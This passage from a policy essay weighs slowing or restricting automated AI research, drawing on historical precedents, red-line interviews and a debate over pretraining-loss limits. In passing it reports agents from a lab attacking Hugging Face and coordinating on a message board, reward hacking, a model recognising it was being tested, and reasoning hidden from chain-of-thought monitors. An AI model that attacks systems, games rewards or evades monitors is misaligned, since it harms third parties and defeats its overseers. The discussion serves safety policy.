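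On August 7 OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its safety policy. On August 18 many tasks involving Astra were still on hold, waiting for more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety research to those systems first. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

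These pauses were real and involved real sacrifices, but they were narrow. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI both set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them. It had said from the start that it would eventually release Astra. By November, Epoch AI was assessing a later version in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

One of OpenAI's new rules may matter more than the two-week pause. When its monitors report a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the staff who investigated the June alarm would have had to justify continuing the test rather than stopping it.

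### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. This is a good reason to prefer a slowdown now to one in 2023, but it would also justify waiting again, since next year's models will be even more informative, and at some point models become too dangerous to learn from.

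Thomas lists several uses for the time, including better methods for seeing inside models, well-funded and practised independent auditors, outside investigations of individual incidents, stronger defences against engineered diseases, and much more automated alignment research. The last item shows why the target of a restriction matters, since a blanket ban on automated research would also stop the automated safety work that was so productive in Anthropic's experiments.

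A company that slows down without moving people to safety work wastes most of the delay. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, quoted by Mowshowitz, believes that only about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers work on the alignment and control problems that self-improvement will raise. If he is right, a two-year slowdown with no change in staffing would produce about 40 researcher-years of work on them, which 200 researchers could do in about ten weeks. Adding researchers can't speed up everything, because legislatures need time to deliberate and some faults show up only after months of use.

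Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that generally favours faster innovation. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, they define pacing as a process in which the government identifies the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks, then encourages companies to move staff and chips from those to safety research and to spreading useful AI through the economy. They argue that innovation as a whole need not slow down. This is more a restriction on automated research than a slowdown, and it looks much like the substitutes discussed earlier.

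### Whether a slowdown only delays the accident

Perrow would ask whether a slower pipeline is less likely to have a catastrophic accident in the end. That depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose developers build ten more generations of models before the models reach some dangerous level, and each generation carries a 3 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 26 percent whether the ten generations take ten months or ten years. The slowdown would only postpone any accident, although nine extra years of life for everyone would be worth having.

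If developers use the time to halve the risk of each generation, the total falls to 14 percent. That is the case for pacing.

A slowdown can also raise the total risk. Suppose the danger comes from running large numbers of capable agents, whatever their generation, and there is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each month. The risk is then about 10 percent over ten months and 70 percent over ten years. A slowdown that did not make the agents safer would only prolong the exposure. The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both views. More capable models did most of the damage, but the message board lasted for weeks because agents kept running while nobody intervened.

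In Perrow's terms, pacing is an attempt to loosen the coupling. Samuel Hammond, another writer Mowshowitz quotes, argues that human delays used to provide "automatic buffers" between models, which gave researchers time to discover what a model could do and everyone else time to adapt. Full automation would remove those buffers, so he wants the industry and government to create artificial ones. If they succeed, a slowdown would do more than delay a normal accident, but it would not reduce complexity, so surprises would continue.

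### Resuming too early, too late or too suddenly

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. This could happen if chips keep accumulating during the halt. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, developers could resume training after a two-year halt with nearly eleven times as much capacity, and progress that would have been gradual might come in one jump. A limit on the rate of progress avoids this jump if the limit still applies during the catch-up, and a halt could also avoid it by covering chip purchases.

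Critics of pauses fear that a temporary stop will become permanent, since a condition like "broad scientific consensus" gives a determined minority of scientists a near-veto. Supporters fear that a pause will end as soon as it becomes expensive, and companies' conduct so far supports their concern. Sanders quoted a 2023 promise by Anthropic to pause scaling whenever scaling outstripped the company's safety procedures, and similar promises by Meta and OpenAI from 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic dropped its promise in 2026. A law would be harder to drop because legislators would have to vote to repeal it. The critics' fear is therefore more plausible for a statutory ban than for a voluntary pause.

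Leicht prefers pacing, which lets developers go faster or slower as conditions change. But he observes that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want, and supporters claim benefits it might not bring. A pause is easy to describe, but anyone proposing a slowdown has to say how fast is too fast, perhaps by limiting how quickly a model's training loss may fall.

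### Opponents of slowing down

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until earlier in 2026, is the best-known opponent. In January he warned that too much pessimism could make the United States "lose the AI race" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). In August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

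Sacks called the idea of an industry body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, a "Trojan horse". Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports his prediction that voluntary standards and pre-release tests would become mandatory and put open models, which anyone can download and run, at a disadvantage. Karpf fears almost the reverse, that oversight will stay voluntary and change nothing. Both think the large companies have designed a system that suits themselves.

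Sacks has a point about open models. A company that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it after a bad test result, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so safety rules will tend to favour closed developers even if nobody intends them to. That is a reason to design the rules carefully, but it is a weaker argument against limits on automated research inside a few very large companies, because those limits would hardly affect most people who use or adapt open models.

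The argument about the race is harder to answer. At the start of 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on. He changed his mind about slowing down after progress accelerated and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Ralston answers that there is little benefit in finishing first if the finish line is at the edge of a cliff, and that China has at least as much reason to want a pause. But this persuades only people who already think the danger is serious. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million will reasonably worry more about losing to China.

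Competition is a stronger objection to stopping alone than to stopping together. Anthropic says that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who is in the lead. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagrees, arguing that the situation is now so dangerous that nobody at a frontier lab should work on capabilities, whatever the others do, and that each person or lab that stops makes it easier for the next. In Conitzer's game, this is the case where r is above 1 and each project adds its own risk, so going ahead is a bad bet even for the company that does it. Mowshowitz did not agree with Irving in August, but said he was much less confident than he had been two weeks earlier.

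Fist and Khan argue that failing to prepare could lead to the heavy-handed government that opponents fear. If automated research causes a crisis, politicians will act even if they are unprepared, and they may then choose a crude measure such as the proposed ban on AI data centres, which would stop useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

### Whether banning automation alone would be enough

Some people who want a stop think that limits on automated research miss the main danger. Amadori argues in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that the world must restrict the development of powerful AI itself for humanity to survive superintelligence. Amadori works at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. On this view, it matters little whether people or machines do the research, because a superintelligence that nobody can control is just as deadly either way.

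In the invented example, full automation delivered the model needed for the cure 18 months sooner than people directing AI would have. On those numbers, a ban on full automation would delay a model that could cause a catastrophe by only 18 months, and human-directed research is getting faster. The ban would also not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since people at OpenAI were still choosing the tests, reading the alarms and deciding whether to go on.

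The argument for banning automated AI research is that it would change how advanced AI is developed, as well as when. If people remain involved in the research, someone can notice that a new model is behaving oddly and refuse to train its successor. Runaway improvement is also less likely if every cycle has to wait for a human decision. And the ban gives up much less than a halt to all frontier development, as long as human-directed research can supply most of the same benefits a little later.

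The right target depends largely on whether human control would be enough. Someone who expects people to catch serious flaws when they have the time and authority to look should want to restrict only automated research. Amadori and the draft treaty expect people to fail even then, so they treat a ban on automation as at best a first step.

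## Technologies that were given up or restricted

All of these proposals ask companies or governments to hold back from something useful. Societies have done this before, sometimes successfully. The five cases below differ in how many people had to agree, what they could use instead, and how easy it was to detect cheating.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was splicing DNA from a monkey virus that carried tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the spliced DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and human intestines. Berg had no plan to put it there, but he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he stopped the work.

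Others went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had given *E. coli* an antibiotic resistance gene. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international meeting had assessed the danger. The letter had no legal force, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, which was the first voluntary one in the history of science.

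The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. Despite outspoken opposition from some of them, the scientists decided that the work should resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the rules in July 1976, which turned the pause into a restriction.

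The rules set four levels of physical containment. The strictest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. For riskier experiments, scientists also had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH banned six kinds of experiment, such as giving drug resistance to organisms that cause disease, though it could make exceptions.

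The restraint held partly because the NIH funded the vast majority of American projects and could withdraw the money. Scientists could also do many of the same experiments in a safer form. Nobody inspected laboratories for secret work during the moratorium, but scientists had little to gain from experiments they couldn't publish. Commercial pressure was only beginning. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, but the first genetically engineered drug, insulin, did not go on sale until 1982.

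The fear proved unfounded. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the laboratory bacteria, and all the bacteria died within days. Researchers also tried to create a dangerous organism by putting a virus's DNA into *E. coli*, then gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations made mice ill, and it did so less often than the virus alone would have. The NIH relaxed its rules in steps from 1978, and by the spring of 1982 it no longer prohibited any class of experiment. Perrow called for restrictions in 1984, after regulators had removed most of them. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without documented harm to public health.

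Some critics suspected that scientists had united to protect their freedom. Most scientists stopped expressing doubts in public around 1977, when members of Congress proposed sixteen bills to regulate the research. Morone and Woodhouse think self-interest played some part but can't be the whole explanation, because a scientist can also build a career by proving the majority wrong. The later safety record also supports their view.

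So scientists will pause their research briefly and accept rules for a few years while they find out whether a danger is real. Nobody learned whether the rules would have lasted if the mice had died and a large industry had depended on the research.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, countries promise never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, although they may still do defensive research. Nearly 190 countries have now agreed to abandon biological weapons in this way. The superpowers gave up little, because they had nuclear weapons, which were better deterrents, and because a disease might infect the side that released it.

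The convention has no inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Ken Alibek, a senior official who later defected, said that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without it.

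American intelligence suspected the Soviet violation but could not prove it. A leading scientist from the programme defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. A project with a workforce the size of a small city's had stayed mostly hidden for more than fifteen years. Some Soviet officials had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections neither side had a good way to reassure the other.

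Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss real weapons work and might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies could object to inspections on much the same grounds.

The leak at Sverdlovsk showed that the fear of accidents was justified, though the outbreak it caused stayed local. The convention still had some value, since most members seem to have kept their promise and hardly any government now defends having these weapons. But it depended on trust, and the member with the largest programme broke its promise from the start.

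### Intermediate-range missiles

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Such missiles in Europe could reach their targets in roughly ten minutes, which left leaders very little time to work out whether a warning was false. In Perrow's terms, removing them loosened the coupling of a system that could kill millions.

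The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was a restriction, because the United States and the Soviet Union could keep good substitutes: similar missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft, and their longer-range missiles. Only two governments had to agree, although the Soviet Union's successor states later took on its obligations.

By the middle of 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside one factory in each country. Satellites could also help check compliance, because missiles are large and have to be built, moved and tested.

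The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and the treaty ended. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, had built a large force of the missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having.

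It is impossible to say whether the fear was justified, since nobody ever fired one of these missiles in a nuclear war or by mistake. The treaty worked well for a long time. Eventually, one party apparently cheated after the inspectors had left, and a country outside the agreement caught up. An AI agreement would also face both problems.

### Nuclear power in Germany and Italy

Italy and Germany abandoned nuclear power, as Perrow recommended. Italians voted against it in a referendum in November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, and the last Italian reactors closed in 1990. In a second Italian referendum in 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, about 94 percent of those who voted rejected a plan to build new reactors.

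Germany's government decided around 2000 to phase out its reactors, extended the deadline in 2010, and withdrew the extension after Fukushima. It closed eight of its 17 reactors within months. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy shortage.

Germany and Italy could easily carry out their decisions to abandon nuclear power because neither needed another country's agreement and nobody can secretly run a large power station. But a country acting alone can remove only its own share of the danger. Germans still live near reactors in neighbouring countries, and Italy replaced its nuclear power with gas, oil and imported electricity, some of it from French reactors.

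Germany replaced its nuclear power with coal, imports and, increasingly, wind and solar power. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that in the first years after 2011 coal and imports filled most of the gap, and that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The renewable share of Germany's electricity grew from about a sixth in 2010 to more than half in 2023. Coal use fell, but it would have fallen faster if the reactors had stayed open.

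Neither Italy nor Germany had suffered a severe reactor accident before giving up nuclear power, which has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal. Italy's government approved a draft law in 2025 to allow new kinds of reactor, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has called his country's exit a serious strategic mistake. But restarting Germany's closed plants would be very difficult because their owners are dismantling them.

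### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it.

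In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues asked other scientists not to create mirror organisms. They could not rule out that these organisms would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had been sceptical at first, and some had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves. In a Think Global Health article, two of the 38 signatories estimated that the technology was 10 to 30 years away.

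The requested restriction might be permanent, since it would end only if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was safe. Scientists could still make single mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs. Chemists can make these without mirror bacteria, so little would be lost by not creating the bacteria.

Adamala and colleagues rejected the solution that had worked for recombinant DNA, a bacterium too weak to live outside the laboratory, because someone else could fairly easily remove the weakness once such a bacterium existed. They want funders to refuse to support the work, and they want controls on earlier steps, such as making a complete mirror genome. They also suggest monitoring who buys mirror-image DNA parts, which would be one of the few ways to notice a violation.

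Support has grown since. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which is drafting policy recommendations, has a co-chair from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for research that creates mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to report forbidden work can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. The policy can't stop privately funded work; that would take further legislation. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in the journal *Science*, notes that no government had yet banned mirror life by law.

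The American policy also shows how a restriction can extend to harmless work. It covers many kinds of research on germs, and microbiologists have objected that its vague wording will hinder efforts to fight disease. About half of the 40 projects that the NIH suspended in 2025 under an earlier order involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics.

Not everyone accepts that mirror life is dangerous. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that some short mirror proteins provoke strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics should still work. If he is right, the fear is exaggerated. Researchers can test part of his argument on individual mirror molecules, without building a mirror bacterium.

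Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. A mirror ribosome would make useful molecules easier to manufacture, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell.

No group is known to be trying to build one. That is encouraging, but nobody could succeed yet, so the restraint hasn't been seriously tested.

### The five cases and AI

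The table compares these cases with automated AI research as it stood in late 2026.

| | Response | Who decided | Who had to agree | Substitute | How violations could be seen | Did the fear prove right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA** | Pause, then restriction | Scientists, then the NIH | One research field | Safer versions of the experiments | Publications, colleagues, funders | No |
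| **Biological weapons** | Abandonment | Governments | Nearly 190 countries | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Mainly through leaks and defectors | Partly |
| **Intermediate-range missiles** | Restriction | Two governments | Two countries | Other missiles | Inspectors and satellites | Unknown |
| **Nuclear power** | Abandonment | Voters and governments | Each country alone | Coal, gas, imports, renewables | Reactors are impossible to hide | Not in Germany or Italy |
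| **Mirror life** | Restriction, perhaps permanent | Scientists and funders so far | Everyone able to build it | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Purchases of special ingredients | Unknown |
| **Automated AI research** | Undecided | Mostly the companies so far | Several companies in at least two countries | AI research that people direct | Poorly, since computing looks much the same from outside | Unknown, after smaller accidents |

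Two of these points make AI research hard to restrict. It involves more parties than the missile treaty, and they gain more by cheating. Anthropic cites that treaty as evidence that countries can check one another's compliance with limits on a complex technology, but adds that such verification systems took decades to build and that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

An agreement is less likely to hold when it has more parties, even if each is fairly trustworthy. If each party has a 95 percent chance of keeping an agreement for ten years, the chance that all of them keep it is about 90 percent with two parties and about 66 percent with eight. The real figure for eight parties could be lower if one party's cheating leads others to cheat.

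### Whether people ever give up useful technologies

Countries have given up useful technologies, although opponents of restraint often say that nobody does. Germany closed all its nuclear reactors, which had supplied about 22 percent of its electricity in 2010. The world also stopped making most chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. These gases worked well in refrigerators because they aren't flammable or toxic, and an industry spokesman in the 1970s had warned against "demolishing a major industry" before the science was certain. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and chemical companies found replacements.

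It is much harder to dismiss the weaker claim that people rarely give up a technology that offers a large advantage over their rivals and has no good substitute. The missile treaty left each side with plenty of other missiles, and biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Soviet leaders, who thought biological weapons did add something, kept them.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to abandon advanced AI altogether. It is a smaller problem for a limit on full automation, because a company could still use AI heavily under human direction. How much smaller depends on how much human direction slows the research. Companies might accept the limit if the slowdown is a tenth, but each will be tempted to cheat if it is nine-tenths.

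The historical record is also a biased sample, because technologies that people drop early leave few traces. Restraint is therefore probably more common than it looks. Suppose scientists think of 100 dangerous technologies, drop 80 of them early and build the other 20, and society later gives up four of those. A historian who studies only the 20 that were built will find that restraint succeeded in one case out of five. A historian who also counts the 80 dropped early will find that it succeeded in 84 cases out of 100.

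But some of those 80 would have been too expensive or wouldn't have worked, so giving them up took no restraint. Lists of famous treaties and moratoriums are biased the other way, since they leave out the technologies that nobody tried to limit. Secret violations also make restraint look more successful than it is; the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, seemed far more successful in 1985 than it does today.

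### How far the DNA precedent goes

Recombinant DNA is the closest of the five cases to automated AI research, because scientists restricted a way of doing research rather than a finished product. They also acted before any disaster, and the warning came from people doing the research. Like Berg's group, the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing had something to lose.

The first difference between Asilomar and AI is funding. No single funder can cut off funding to the leading AI companies as the NIH could to a laboratory. The companies raise their own capital, sell what they discover and may lose their lead if they stop. In 2004 Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work as well on newer disputes, partly because economic self-interest often complicates them. He was thinking of subjects such as stem cells and genetically modified crops, but the point applies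 even more strongly to AI.

AI is harder to contain than the bacteria used in genetic research. Biologists could use weakened strains because the bacteria only had to carry genes, but an AI model too weak to cause trouble outside the laboratory would probably be too weak to do research.

A scientist who agreed in the 1970s to stop certain experiments knew whether he was still running them, but a company with thousands of AI agents may agree to a limit in good faith and not know whether its agents are keeping to it.

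The five cases therefore give only modest support to the claim that AI research can be restrained. Rivals have kept agreements for decades, but restraint lasted best when the parties gave up little or could watch one another closely. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists who warned about mirror life, told BBC Science Focus that his subject is easier than most because the useful molecules are not very dangerous and the dangerous bacteria are not very useful. In automated AI research, the same system can be both useful and dangerous.

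Oehm also concluded from the history of regulation that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome", because a small violation then puts everyone at risk. For AI, this would mean setting the limit well before people stop making any decisions, perhaps while AI leads most of the work and people still approve it.

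## Whether a restriction could be defined, checked and kept

A law against fully automated AI research would have to define that research, give inspectors a way to detect it, and give developers enough reason to comply.

### Where to draw the line

A ban on "AI that improves AI" would be far too broad. Programmers already use AI for most of their code, and even a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a chip, can make training faster.

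A law could instead limit how much of the research AI does, but companies could get around this by changing how they count tasks. Suppose the law says that AI may lead no more than 45 percent of a company's research tasks, and AI leads 30 out of 60. If the company counts ten of the human-led tasks as two tasks each, AI leads 30 out of 70, or 43 percent, and the company complies without changing how anyone works.

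It makes more sense to base the law on human decisions, such as the approval of each large training run. Such a law is easy to write, but it leaves open what counts as a decision. Conitzer asks whether a process is still self-improvement if people only supply the hardware or approve the next step and AI does the rest. He compares the approver to a judge who must decide on bail after opaque software has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program, a manager will find it very hard to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for its successor. The law would therefore also need to test whether the approver understands the decision, for example through a comprehension audit.

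### What AI researchers think of red lines

A red line is a limit that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if anyone crosses it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether automated research needed a red line. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest worked at other companies or nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

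Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that automation would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, researchers feared AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies.

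These numbers are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and those who worry about self-improvement may have been more willing to talk about it. The interviews also took place almost a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so opinions may have changed.

Despite their worries, the researchers were divided on red lines. A line precise enough to enforce may have little to do with the danger. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes," a forecaster told Field and colleagues. A limit on benchmark scores, for example, is easy to check but could rule out harmless models and miss dangerous ones. A researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some thought that enforcement would take an unjustifiable amount of surveillance. A line would also be hard to time,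 since it would block useful work if drawn too early and be useless if drawn too late.

One former frontier researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is a good argument for red lines, because companies under pressure find reasons to carry on, as OpenAI's staff did after the June alarm, and a crude rule is harder to argue with than a colleague's judgement.

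Almost all the researchers favoured transparency, such as compulsory reports on how much of a company's research is done by AI. This would be useful whatever else governments decide. But OpenAI knew about its agents' message board and let the test continue, so transparency works only if someone has the duty or the power to act on what it reveals.

### A limit on how well models predict

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a limit that doesn't require defining automated research. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss and use that measure in shared safety standards.

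Pretraining is the first stage of making a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and developers average this over text the model has never seen. The average loss would be zero if the model always gave the right token a probability of one, and −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, if it always gave the right token a probability of one half.

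OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own code. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the debate, the loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from about 40 percent for GPT-4o to 48 percent for the unreleased model.

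Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal at length. Under his proposal, developers would promise not to cross a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. They would first have to reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

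Such a limit could start to matter very soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four months. At the old rate, this would take about a year and a half and nearly two and a half years, respectively. The measured acceleration may be inaccurate, since OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but doubts that it is.

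A loss limit applies no matter how much of the research is automated, so a company couldn't escape it by claiming that people were in charge. But for the same reason, it is more a general slowdown than a restriction on automated research. It would stop a team of people whose model's loss fell below the limit, but allow a fully automated pipeline whose models stayed above it.

Companies would also need to measure loss the same way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and a third party could supply a common test text.

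### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In it he published the company's loss figures and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. 机器之心 gives the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

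| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, a much more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 might therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress during that period.

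Kaplan's next objection is that developers could easily make a model's loss look worse without harming the finished product, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by training the model partly on a different objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost a company almost nothing. To make a model look worse on capability tests, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be very capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to a letter that occurs in real text. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler ones could be hard to tell from ordinary design choices.

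Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He gives misalignment scores for four models that went through similar training after pretraining. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores are 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 (lower is better), so a stronger pretrained model may be easier to align.

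Kaplan admits that this evidence is preliminary. It covers four models from one company, and the model with the best score was also the most likely to recognise that it was taking a test. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a stronger pretrained model can do more reasoning without writing it down, which would make it harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that there is also evidence for this, but he thinks monitors can improve along with the models.

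Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still think a loss limit enforced by a reasonable third party would be better than nothing, but they see two further problems. Companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, and a company that broke it could use them all at once. Today's pretrained models may also be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. If so, a company could fully automate its research without crossing the limit.

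Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research and how involved people remain. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also thinks AI's share of the work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. These measures are closer to what a restriction on automated research needs to control.

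Kaplan also supports Amodei's idea of a cooling-off period, in which a company would wait some days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. This comes closer than anything else in the debate to a rule for the pipeline itself. It is also fairly easy to check, because an evaluator with access to the company's records can compare the date the model finished training with the date it started that research.

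### What inspectors could see

Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could look for large, single-purpose objects. A training run is harder to identify because the data center would look much the same if its chips were answering customers' questions. A company can also split the run among several data centers, and the finished model is a file that fits on a few disks.

The buildings and the chips are much easier to find. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see its power lines and cooling equipment. Only a few factories make the most advanced AI chips, so governments could record who buys them and check that the chips stay where their owners say they are. This would show how much computing power each company or country has, but not how it uses that power.

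To check compliance, inspectors would need evidence from inside the company. Chips could keep logs that their owners can't alter, and inspectors could rerun randomly chosen parts of a declared training run to confirm that they produce the declared result. Inspectors would also have to account for the company's other computing, since it could declare one run honestly and hide another.

Several American laws try to simplify the problem by setting a threshold of computing power. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. But in December Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer that did nothing to limit its pace could still stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations.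 Since June, Anthropic has wanted the threshold lowered to 10²⁵.

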